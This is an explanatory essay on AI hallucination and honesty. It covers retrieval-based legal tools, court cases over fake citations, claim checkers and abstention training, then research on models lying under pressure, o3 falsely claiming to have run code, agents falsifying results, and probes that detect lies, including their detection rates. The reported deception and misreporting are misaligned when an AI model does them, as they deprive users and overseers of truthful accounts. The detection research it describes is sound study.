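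| Software development | The programming team for code that fails, the software's users for hidden faults | Within minutes or hours if the code fails a test, after months for many security holes | Strong for visible failures, moderate or weak for hidden ones |
| Consumer chat | The user, and sometimes the people the answer is about | Often never, unless the answer is absurd or the user already knows the subject | Weak for obscure errors, moderate for conspicuous ones that damage the developer's reputation |

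## Retrieval, checking and trained abstention

The fourth premise is that spending on hallucination reduces false answers in the products people use. The four main methods are giving the model documents to answer from, checking its claims against a source, comparing several of its answers to the same question, and training it to say "I don't know". The rise in AA-Omniscience scores between November 2025 and September 2026 suggests that something worked. But the test excludes web search, and the scores don't show which methods developers used.

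### How retrieval works and where it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and the model then answers from them. AI tools for legal research usually work this way, as do many customer-service chatbots. Suppose the letting assistant from the earlier example uses RAG, and a landlord asks it how much notice she must give a tenant.

Before anyone asks a question, the system has to build an index. It splits the statutes and guidance into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and stores each one with a list of numbers that roughly represents its subject. Indexing fails if the documents are wrong or out of date, or if the split leaves a rule in one passage and its exception in another. *Mata v. Avianca* caused an indexing failure in June 2023, after Judge Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as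 an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis at first included the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

When the landlord asks her question, the system turns it into numbers too and searches for passages with similar numbers, often alongside an ordinary keyword search. The search can miss the right passage if the statute says "termination of tenancy" and she wrote "get him out", or it can find a passage about another state's law that looks just as relevant. A ranking program then orders the results and the system keeps only the top few, so if the passage she needs ranks sixth and the system keeps five, the language model doesn't receive it.

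The model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages. It may ignore them and rely on what it learned in training, blend two of them into a rule that neither contains, or mistake one side's argument for the court's decision. Finally, the system attaches citations and may link a sentence to a real document that doesn't support it. Ordinary legal databases have had a similar problem. UNC Law Library reports that both services have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation.

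Suppose the system finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model uses that passage faithfully 95% of the time. Then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of answers have proper support. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 lack the right passage and another 45 misuse it. Making the model perfectly faithful would only cut the number of unsupported answers from 145 to 100, so a company running this system should probably improve its search first. If each answer instead needs three passages, and the system finds each one 90% of the time independently of the others, the share with proper support falls to 0.90³ × 0.95, or about 69%.

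Some of the 145 unsupported answers would still be true, because the model may have learned the notice period in training. Some of the 855 supported ones would be false, because a document may be out of date. Retrieval works better if the model also abstains when the search finds nothing useful. If it did that for 80 of the 100 questions without the right passage, only 65 unsupported answers would reach landlords.

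### Legal products advertised as free of hallucination

By 2024 some legal publishers claimed that RAG eliminated hallucinations or guaranteed hallucination-free citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free*, tested that claim on three products. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote more than 200 questions and registered their design in advance, which made it harder to adjust the test after seeing the results. The questions covered general legal research, particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and simple facts about cases, and some contained a false assumption. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

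LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research did so on about 33%. GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated on 43%. So retrieval helped, but much less than the companies had advertised. Although Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at similar rates, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

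Two of the errors show why access to the right sources isn't enough. Asked about the current legal test for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Decades of decisions apply the old standard, and a search for similar text will readily find them. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise of a question about why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, when in fact she had joined the majority.

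Both vendors objected to the study. Its first version, from May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters hadn't given the researchers access to it. Thomson Reuters complained that Practical Law was the wrong product for many of the questions, then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. The company said its own tests, based on how customers used the tool, found it about 90% accurate. LexisNexis said its promise applied to linked citations, meaning that a case with a link would be real.

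Thomson Reuters had a point. Questions with traps probably produce more errors than ordinary ones, so both figures could be right for different sets of questions. But customers can't check a vendor's internal test, and 90% accuracy still leaves one answer in ten wrong or incomplete. The LexisNexis defence is weaker, because a link to a real case doesn't help much if the case doesn't support the answer, and few buyers would read "hallucination-free" so narrowly.

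The tools have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI* recommends reading the study with caution in 2026 because it appears to describe older versions. Thomson Reuters' advertising remains confident. Its *Responsible AI in courts* promises that CoCounsel, which answers with RAG, grounds answers "ONLY in our trusted content", and its *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* credits professional AI with "over 95% accuracy and traceability". But a traceable answer can still be inaccurate, because the source it cites may not support it.

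A newer comparison suggests that specialist tools have lost some of their advantage, because general chatbots can now search too. In October 2025 Vals AI published results for three legal research products and ChatGPT on about 200 questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products, but they cited better sources. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part, so the study doesn't show whether their tools have improved.

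FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind launched in December 2024, tests the answering step separately. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words, and a request such as a summary. Other AI models judge the response. They first reject any response that doesn't address the request, so a model can't do well by saying almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports every claim. In December 2025 Google expanded the FACTS leaderboard with tests of memory, web search and answering questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score at that launch, 68.8%, and scored about 69% on grounding.

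One unsupported claim is enough to fail a whole response, which makes that grounding score look poor beside the 95% in the worked example, especially as the model already had the right document. If a response contains ten claims, and the document supports each one 96.4% of the time, about 69% of responses will pass. The 69% is the relevant figure for a reader who relies on the whole summary, and the 96.4% for one who wants a single fact from it.

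### Lawyers who blamed a paid tool

Court cases could show whether newer legal products still produce errors in ordinary work, but the record usually doesn't establish which tool was responsible. Only about a fifth of the American entries that Vaquill AI examined name a tool, and even then the name may come only from the lawyer under scrutiny.

The best-supported example is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026. *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judges' account of how they first became suspicious because the file containing the main brief was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". According to the AI Incident Database, the court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted using CoCounsel to draft his briefs, which reportedly contained false quotations and misleading descriptions of precedent. The court appointed a new lawyer and restarted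 the briefing, and Howe lost his pay for the case. The file name and the admission are good evidence that he used the tool, but they don't show how much of the faulty text came from it and how much Howe changed. Still, he filed the main brief in October 2025, so the case involves a much later product than the ones in the Stanford study.

The evidence is thinner in *Hill v. Workday* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer for the plaintiff, filed a letter that cited a nonexistent New York decision. She told Judge Peter Kang under oath that she had used CoCounsel, which her firm had just acquired, and that her paralegal had missed the bad citation. She also suggested, first in writing and then at the hearing, that the citation had been copied or pasted incorrectly. Kang found a copying error improbable because the docket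 number, court and date were all wrong. He thought the citation looked like an AI hallucination, but he called its source unclear and decided he didn't need to identify it because Cervantes was responsible either way.

Kang doubted the glitch partly because of Westlaw's own statements about its tools' accuracy. Those statements are advertising, so they are poor evidence of whether a particular citation came from the product.

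In April 2026 Kang ordered Cervantes' supervisor, Lenden Webb, to personally pay a $1,001 fine. This time Kang wrote, in the same court's *Hill v. Workday* (2026), that AI had partly caused the fake citation and that Cervantes' use of the tool had led to the errors. Kang cited no CoCounsel output to support this stronger wording. Webb said he had read Thomson Reuters' disclaimer about accuracy, but that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the program could hallucinate. If his account is right, the seller's false assurance made it even harder for a buyer to tell a good tool from a bad one.

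*Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, from the same month, gives no real support for blaming a legal product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the ruling of Gabriel Gorenstein, a federal magistrate judge in New York, who fined the lawyer Tricia Lindsay $2,500 over invented cases in two briefs. She first said she had relied on "established legal research platforms", without naming any. According to the longer extract that Reason carried, she later claimed that AI features in Lexis might well have generated the citations, but she didn't identify the features or show how they had done it. Gorenstein rejected the explanation and found that she had used an AI program, which he didn't name.

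He also wrote that there was no evidence of any established research platform generating fabricated citations. That was fair on the evidence Lindsay gave him, but too generous as a general rule. The Stanford study had found plenty of false statements in answers from established platforms, though many of those errors were misreadings of real sources. Lindsay's story became harder to believe when, after the judge ordered her to explain herself, she filed two more papers with false citations.

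A federal *Sanctions Order* against the lawyer David Stich attributes several fabricated citations to Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool, but cites Stich's own declaration as the source. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that eight fake citations in a Philadelphia case came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". In what appears to be the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described the eight more mildly, as citations to authorities that didn't support the lawyers' points, came from the wrong jurisdiction or didn't contain the words quoted. Both a retrieval tool that misuses real documents and a lawyer working in a hurry would produce errors like these.

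Lawyers have a reason to name a respected product, since relying on Westlaw sounds more careful than relying on a free chatbot. Saved prompts and answers would often show which tool produced a false citation. Kang's standing order already requires lawyers who use AI to keep records, such as saved prompts, that can prove they followed his rules. If more judges asked for these records, buyers could learn something useful about the products from their decisions. So far, these cases show that buying a professional tool doesn't prevent false citations when nobody checks them, but they can't show how often such tools invent one.

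### Checking each claim

After a model writes an answer, a claim checker splits it into separate statements, finds a source for each, and tests whether the source supports the statement. It can then delete the unsupported statements, flag them, or have the model rewrite them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell similar checks to companies that build chatbots on their cloud services.

The checker is often another language model, so it makes mistakes too. In 2024, Google DeepMind published one called SAFE that looks up each claim with Google Search. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76. That is a good result for a checker that cost less than a twentieth as much as the human raters, but SAFE was still wrong in about a quarter of those cases. The pages it finds through search can also be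 false.

A checker's effect on a product depends on how many errors it catches and how many good answers it blocks. Of the letting assistant's 1,000 answers, 145 lacked support. If a checker catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, it stops 116 bad answers and about 43 good ones. Landlords then receive 841 answers, of which 29, or 3.4%, lack support. The checker cuts the share of unsupported answers by about three quarters, but more than a quarter of the answers it blocks are good.

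A citation checker appears to have raised a false alarm in *Dixon v. Cartagena*, a New York case described in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026). The entertainment company Roc Nation accused a lawyer named Blackburn of filing hallucinated citations. Seventeen of his quotations didn't match the cases he cited. He replied with a list of 40 supposed errors in Roc Nation's own papers, compiled with a citation-checking tool. According to one entry, a quotation did not appear in the Supreme Court case *Bridge*. Roc Nation answered that it had quoted a different case, and had mentioned *Bridge* only because *Bridge* later overrode part of that case. The judge checked Roc Nation's citations herself and criticised only Blackburn. A checker that pairs a quotation with the wrong source will report an error where there is none, and someone still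 has to read the case to discover the mistake.

After its own error, Webb's firm adopted a program called Clearbrief to check citations and had staff read every case. The firm's added spending went partly to the maker of a checking tool and partly to wages, and neither gives the developer of the original tool a direct reason to improve it.

Amazon Web Services also sells a stricter check based on formal logic. A company uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into logical rules for the company to review. When the chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the answer into the same logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the rules prove the answer, contradict it or leave it open. For example, Air Canada could have stored the rule that a bereavement discount is available only if the passenger applies before travelling. The solver would have flagged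 the chatbot's advice to Jake Moffatt, that he could claim afterwards, as a contradiction.

The logic is reliable because a solver applies the rules exactly. Errors can still enter when a language model translates the policy or the answer, and a wrong policy produces wrong rules. Amazon advertises accuracy of "up to 99%", which is a vendor's figure and an upper limit. The method covers only questions that the rules can settle. It suits refund policies, leave entitlements and loan conditions, but it can't check a historical date unless the date is already in the rules.

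### Comparing repeated answers

The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on four leading models is similar to, but simpler than, a method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Both detect hallucinations by comparing a model's answers with each other, without consulting any source.

The difficulty is that a model can also phrase one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sampled several answers to each question, typically ten, and had a language model group together those that implied each other. Then they calculated the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across meanings:

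semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split five, three and two, it is about 1.03. Ten different birthdays give ln 10, or about 2.30, and the system should withhold the answer or warn the user.

They tested the measure on trivia, medical and other questions, using models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Given one right answer and one wrong one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time on average. For a simpler measure that ignored meaning, the figure was about 69%. The method is useful but takes a lot of computation, since the system must generate many answers to deliver one. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a falsehood it learned from its training text.

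Later work has tried to make the measure more fine-grained or reduce the computation it needs. Nikitin and colleagues allowed answers to be partly similar, instead of treating any two as either matching or not. Kossen and colleagues trained detectors that estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined repeated answers with two other signals. The system measures *A*, the agreement among three answers, *P*, how similar the answer stays when someone rephrases the question, and *C*, the share of words in the answer that also appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if

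1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55

She tried this filter on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions, ten of each of five types. It never blocked an answer to a question that the supplied text could answer. But when the text contained two contradictory sources, the filter let through seven of ten answers from GPT-4o and seven of ten from GPT-4o-mini. Both models tended to pick one source and stick to it. Even the lowest values of the three signals on those questions, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give a result of 0.54, just under the limit.

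Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Neither hallucinated on any of the 50 questions, though each wrongly declined one it could have answered. Adding the filter to the instruction didn't improve their results, but it reduced the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's hallucinations from three to two. In another test, with 100 questions and no supporting text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the filter. But every answer in that test counted as a hallucination, even a true one, so a program that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The tests used few questions and old models, so they only suggest that companies should try the cheap instruction before paying to generate every answer several times.

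### Rewarding "I don't know"

Further training can change the habits that instructions and filters work around. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach two small models, IBM's Granite (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (4 billion), to abstain. The main experiment used multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added to the four options. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention a reward *r* that the researchers varied. Each model trained on about 8,000 questions and was tested on about 100.

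Like a penalty on a test, these rewards determine how sure a model should be before it answers. The threshold here is (1 + *r*)/2, which the table lists beside the results, in rounded percentages.

| Training | Answer only if more than | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, "I don't know" offered | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| *r* = −0.5 | 25% sure | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
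| *r* = −0.25 | 37.5% sure | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| *r* = 0 | 50% sure | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| *r* = 0.3 | 65% sure | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At *r* = −0.5 neither model abstained. This makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so earns −0.5 on average, the same as abstaining. As *r* rose, Granite changed abruptly from answering nearly everything to answering nothing. It was initially right a little less than half the time, and a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would behave much like this, abstaining on every question once the threshold passed its average accuracy. But Granite could tell them apart to some extent, since at *r* = 0 it was right on about 71% of the few questions it attempted.

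Qwen gave the most useful result. At *r* = 0.3, its wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, too large a drop to put down to chance even with 100 questions. But its right answers also fell, from 65% to 48%, so it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Qwen scores about 38 both before and after training. If it loses three times as many, the score rises from about −17 to 17. The training therefore helps only in uses where a wrong answer matters more than a right one.

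Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Their results support this less well than the paper suggests. The 17-point loss of accuracy at *r* = 0.3 is substantial, and at the two rewards just below that, Qwen gave at least as many wrong answers as the untrained model given the option to abstain.

The method worked poorly on mathematics problems without multiple-choice options. Granite almost never said "I don't know" on its own, so the training had no abstentions to reward. Granite became better at mathematics instead, with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. The researchers then tried first showing the model examples in which "I don't know" was the correct response. In one version they chose 30% of the examples at random, and Granite ended up with 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% abstained. In another they chose the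 questions Granite had got wrong, which should teach it the limits of its knowledge, but the result was worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers attribute this to the many abstentions in those examples, which left the model saying "I don't know" about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

Other researchers have had better results with the same basic idea. The 2025 paper *TruthRL* also rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and scored abstentions in between. Its models hallucinated less than models rewarded only for right answers, both with and without retrieval. The evidence for the leading commercial models, which are far larger than the models in these studies, is indirect. The shift towards abstaining between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is what outsiders would see if abstention training had worked.

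### What each method changes

All four methods can reduce false answers, so the fourth premise holds in a modest form. None of them eliminates false answers, and companies often combine the methods because each fails in different cases.

| Method | What it changes | Errors it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The information supplied to the model | Missing or outdated documents, and misuse of the right ones |
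| Claim checking, including formal rules | The filter on the model's output | Errors in the source or the rules, and claims the checker misjudges |
| Comparing repeated answers | The filter on the model's output | Errors the model repeats consistently |
| Abstention training | The model's own behaviour | Errors the model is confident about |

The division also affects who can pay for the work. A law firm or airline can add retrieval and filters to a model it rents, and keep most of the benefit. But those additions protect only the product that contains them. The same model will guess as often as before in another company's chatbot, or in the same company's chatbot if an engineer removes the filter to save money. Only someone who can alter the model, usually its developer, can train it to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Every customer then gets the trained model, including those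 who didn't ask for it.

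## Accuracy, honesty and staying within instructions

The fifth premise is that reducing false answers also lowers catastrophic risk. It sounds plausible partly because the word "reliable" covers three separate properties. Accuracy means being right. Honesty means reporting what the model's own internal information supports. Staying within instructions means doing only what the user or the company deploying the model has authorised.

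Suppose everything a model has learned points to Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If someone tells it to lie and it answers "Canberra", it is being dishonest, even though Canberra is the capital. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) would class that second answer as a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false.

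Four cases show how the properties combine. In the first, a model has no information about someone's birthday but names a date anyway. In the second, a model gives the correct poverty rate when asked directly, but a false one when writing a press statement for a client who would like a different number. In the third, an agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, claims to have run a test that it never ran. In the fourth, a landlord asks her letting assistant to draft an eviction notice, and it drafts the notice, emails it to the tenant, and tells her exactly what it did.

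| Case | Accurate? | Honest? | Within instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a birthday | Almost never | Depends on whether it has information that it is guessing | Yes, unless the user asked it not to guess |
| Contradicts a fact it knows | No | No | Often yes, because the client wanted the falsehood |
| Claims a test it never ran | Not about the test, though the rest may be right | Disputed | No, if the user asked for the test |
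| Emails the notice and reports it | Yes | Yes | No |

Retrieval, claim checking and abstention training mainly address the first case. A hallucination test would not flag the fourth case, because the assistant's report is true.

### Lying under pressure

A benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI addresses the second case. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. For their purposes, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They leave open whether a language model can believe things as people do.

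Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a verifiable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model first receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which honesty conflicts with some other aim. To establish what the model believes, the researchers then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, in separate conversations, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares the results. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. A model that is sincerely wrong about the poverty rate is therefore marked as inaccurate but not as lying.

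Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were widely used in early 2025. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, DeepSeek-V3 on 54% and GPT-4o on 45%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the ten models in their main list, 27%. No model in their comparison was plainly honest on more than 46% of examples. The remaining responses were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief, and neither counts as a lie. Claude's honesty score of 73% therefore includes at least 27 points for examples on which it didn't give an honest answer.

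Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, and a model without a belief can't lie under this definition. Even so, the result shows that learning more facts isn't enough to stop models from lying.

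For the benchmark, Ren and colleagues wrote situations in which the output could plausibly deceive someone and left out obvious fiction, but they didn't check for intent directly. Their automated labels agreed with human ones on 86% of 150 examples, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been honest, its reply matched their label 84% of the time, which gives some reason to think the test measures more than confusion.

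Companies have since replaced these models, but the behaviour hasn't gone away. Hollinsworth and colleagues found in 2026 that prominent open-weight models lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure. *AgentDecept* (2026) documents agents that falsify or conceal things when a task pressures them.

A model that lies may be following its instructions perfectly. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK, including one in which the system prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The commercial case for honesty is weaker than the case for accuracy because the deployer writes the system prompt and pays for the model, while the user is the one deceived. Hardly any businesses want a chatbot that gets their prices wrong, but some might like one that denies a known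 fault in a product.

Ren and colleagues also accuse developers of presenting accuracy as honesty. They cite Anthropic's 2023 documentation for Claude 2, which described honesty evaluations as tests of whether the model gave accurate and factual information. A model can improve on such a test just by learning more, without becoming any less likely to contradict what it has learned.

Simple remedies helped somewhat. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12 points for one small Llama 2 model and by 9 for another. Training the models so that their internal activity resembled what honest prompts produce raised the scores by 7 and 13 points, respectively. These were old models, and they still lied often.

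### The test that never ran

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these conversations, but it repeatedly claimed to have run code. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 supplied one and said it had checked the number with a Python program. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

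These claims were false, but they may not have been lies. One explanation Transluce considered is that o3 no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it produced a plausible account. If so, o3 was hallucinating about itself. Transluce also suggested that training that rewards correct final answers may do nothing to discourage false accounts of how the model reached them.

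Some of the details look like improvisation. One user described o3 claiming to have needed a weekend to read documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. That lie would gain the model nothing, since the true figure is more impressive, but a person with the same task might have said the same thing. The excuse about the copying error is harder to explain as improvisation, because it protected the earlier claim. o3 also had some evidence against its story, since the conversation contained no record of any program running.

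OpenAI's figures, which Willison (2025) reproduced, show that o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 on a test of questions about people, at 59% against 47%, but also hallucinated more, at 33% against 16%. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so made both more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones.

The right fix depends on the explanation. If o3 was filling in a gap in its memory, giving it access to its earlier work should help. If it had learned that claiming to have checked earns better ratings, that access wouldn't change the incentive. Either way, the harm is the same for a programmer who releases untested code because an agent said the tests had passed. She can protect herself without knowing the cause by checking a log of the agent's actions to see whether the tests ran.

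### Whether a guessing model knows it is guessing

Researchers can look inside a model for signals that reflect the limits of its knowledge. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) traced what determines whether the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model answers a question. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a familiar name.

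One group of features leads the model to decline to answer, and it is active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, "known entity" features suppress that group and the model answers. For example, it answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they switched on the known-entity features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

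The suppression can also happen by mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. In cases like this, the signal that should have marked the answer as a guess was wrong, so it makes little sense to accuse the model of hiding its ignorance.

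Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a different failure, in which the model has a useful signal and answers anyway. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that either had no definite answer or came with a text from which the answer was missing, mixed with answerable ones. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible opening a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtract the score of the best opening that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the score of the best opening that begins an answer:

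margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and in 97.6% of cases the sign matched what the model then did. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin in about 81% of pairs on average, so the models distinguished between them to some extent. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

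The margin is the sum of contributions from the model's components. Nguyen and colleagues found that typically about 5% of them largely determined its sign. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining mostly act in later layers and are often too weak to reverse the total. Amplifying these later components up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it also raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%.

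The researchers did better by training a small classifier on the contributions of these components to decide whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The model evidently contained some information about which questions were unanswerable that was lost when the contributions were added together.

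This comes closest to showing that a model guesses despite its own information to the contrary, but "knows" is still too strong a word. The classifier learned from questions that people had already labelled, and a model can't necessarily use information that an outside program can extract from it. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as someone's birthday. A model that gets a birthday wrong may have no comparable warning.

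### Probes for invented names and dates

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates something about its output. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They had several models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude search the web and label each name or date as supported or not. The probes learned to predict those labels. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at each chunk of text and converts it into a probability.

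On long answers from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, the best probe gave an invented item a higher score than a genuine one in about 90% of pairs. A version of semantic entropy, a method that compares repeated answers, did so in 71% of pairs and needed far more computation. But when the threshold was set so that the probe wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, it caught only 72% of invented ones. At that threshold, if a report contained 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 were invented, the probe would flag 72 invented items and 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

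Errors in the labels limit these results. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the items they hadn't changed. They also tried making the model stop and say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score got too high. Reducing hallucination meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real products.

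A hallucination probe attached to one model could also detect inventions in text written by another model, usually with only a small loss of performance. The probed model has no access to the internal state of the model that wrote the text, so the probe must be relying at least in part on signs that a well-read outsider might also notice, such as a suspicious citation. A probe's success therefore doesn't prove that the model that wrote the text had internal information that it was making things up.

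A signal that detects an error may not help fix it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations, but that steering the model's activity with the detected signal produced no improvement.

### Whether probes catch deliberate falsehoods

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on invented details, but a lie needn't contain any. For example, a model that can answer a dangerous chemistry question might claim it can't, and "I don't know" contains no false name or date to flag. *Liars' Bench*, a collection of about 73,000 lies and honest responses, includes lies of this type. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), another language model can't detect them by reading the transcripts, because the same reply would be honest from a model that lacked the knowledge. The researchers instead measured the model's internal activity while it processed a denial,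 and used the difference between questions it could answer and questions nobody could to detect lies. A signal about what a model knows can therefore help detect one kind of lie, the false claim of ignorance.

Detecting other kinds of lies requires different signals. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on flattering lies. They also did poorly when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, which made true statements the unexpected ones. A probe trained on every type did well on all of them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends choosing probes for particular kinds of deception, which works only if developers can anticipate how a model might lie.

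Many experiments produce lies by telling a model to lie, which is convenient but may make the lies too easy to detect. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared these lies with those of models that researchers had trained to lie. For detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning, typical accuracy fell from 81–85% on the instructed lies to 50–65% on the trained ones, where chance is 50%. The paper also suggests that some of the models researchers use as trained liars may not be lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks often mistake ignorance for deception. If the test cases mix lies with honest mistakes, a detector can score well by finding the mistakes.

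Role-play also complicates lie detection, because a detector might judge a character's claims by the model's own information or by the character's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They conclude that current probes are "far from reliable", partly because truth tends to coincide with other things in the training data.

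Lie detection has also had successes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models to deny having a hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. Their denials were identical, so nobody could have identified the lie from the text. A probe that reads the models' internal activity, trained on more than 150,000 varied examples, scored the lie higher than the true denial in 99.5% of pairs. This is strong evidence that internal activity can reveal a deliberate falsehood, though it comes from models whose goals the researchers had installed.

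A monitor also has to avoid too many false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, a probe for falsified claims ranked 98% of pairs correctly. It caught 57% of the runs that contained a falsification when its threshold wrongly flagged 2% of innocent turns, but only 19% when the threshold wrongly flagged 1%. An agent may take hundreds of turns in a day, so a company might well want a false alarm rate below 1%.

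### Training models to confess

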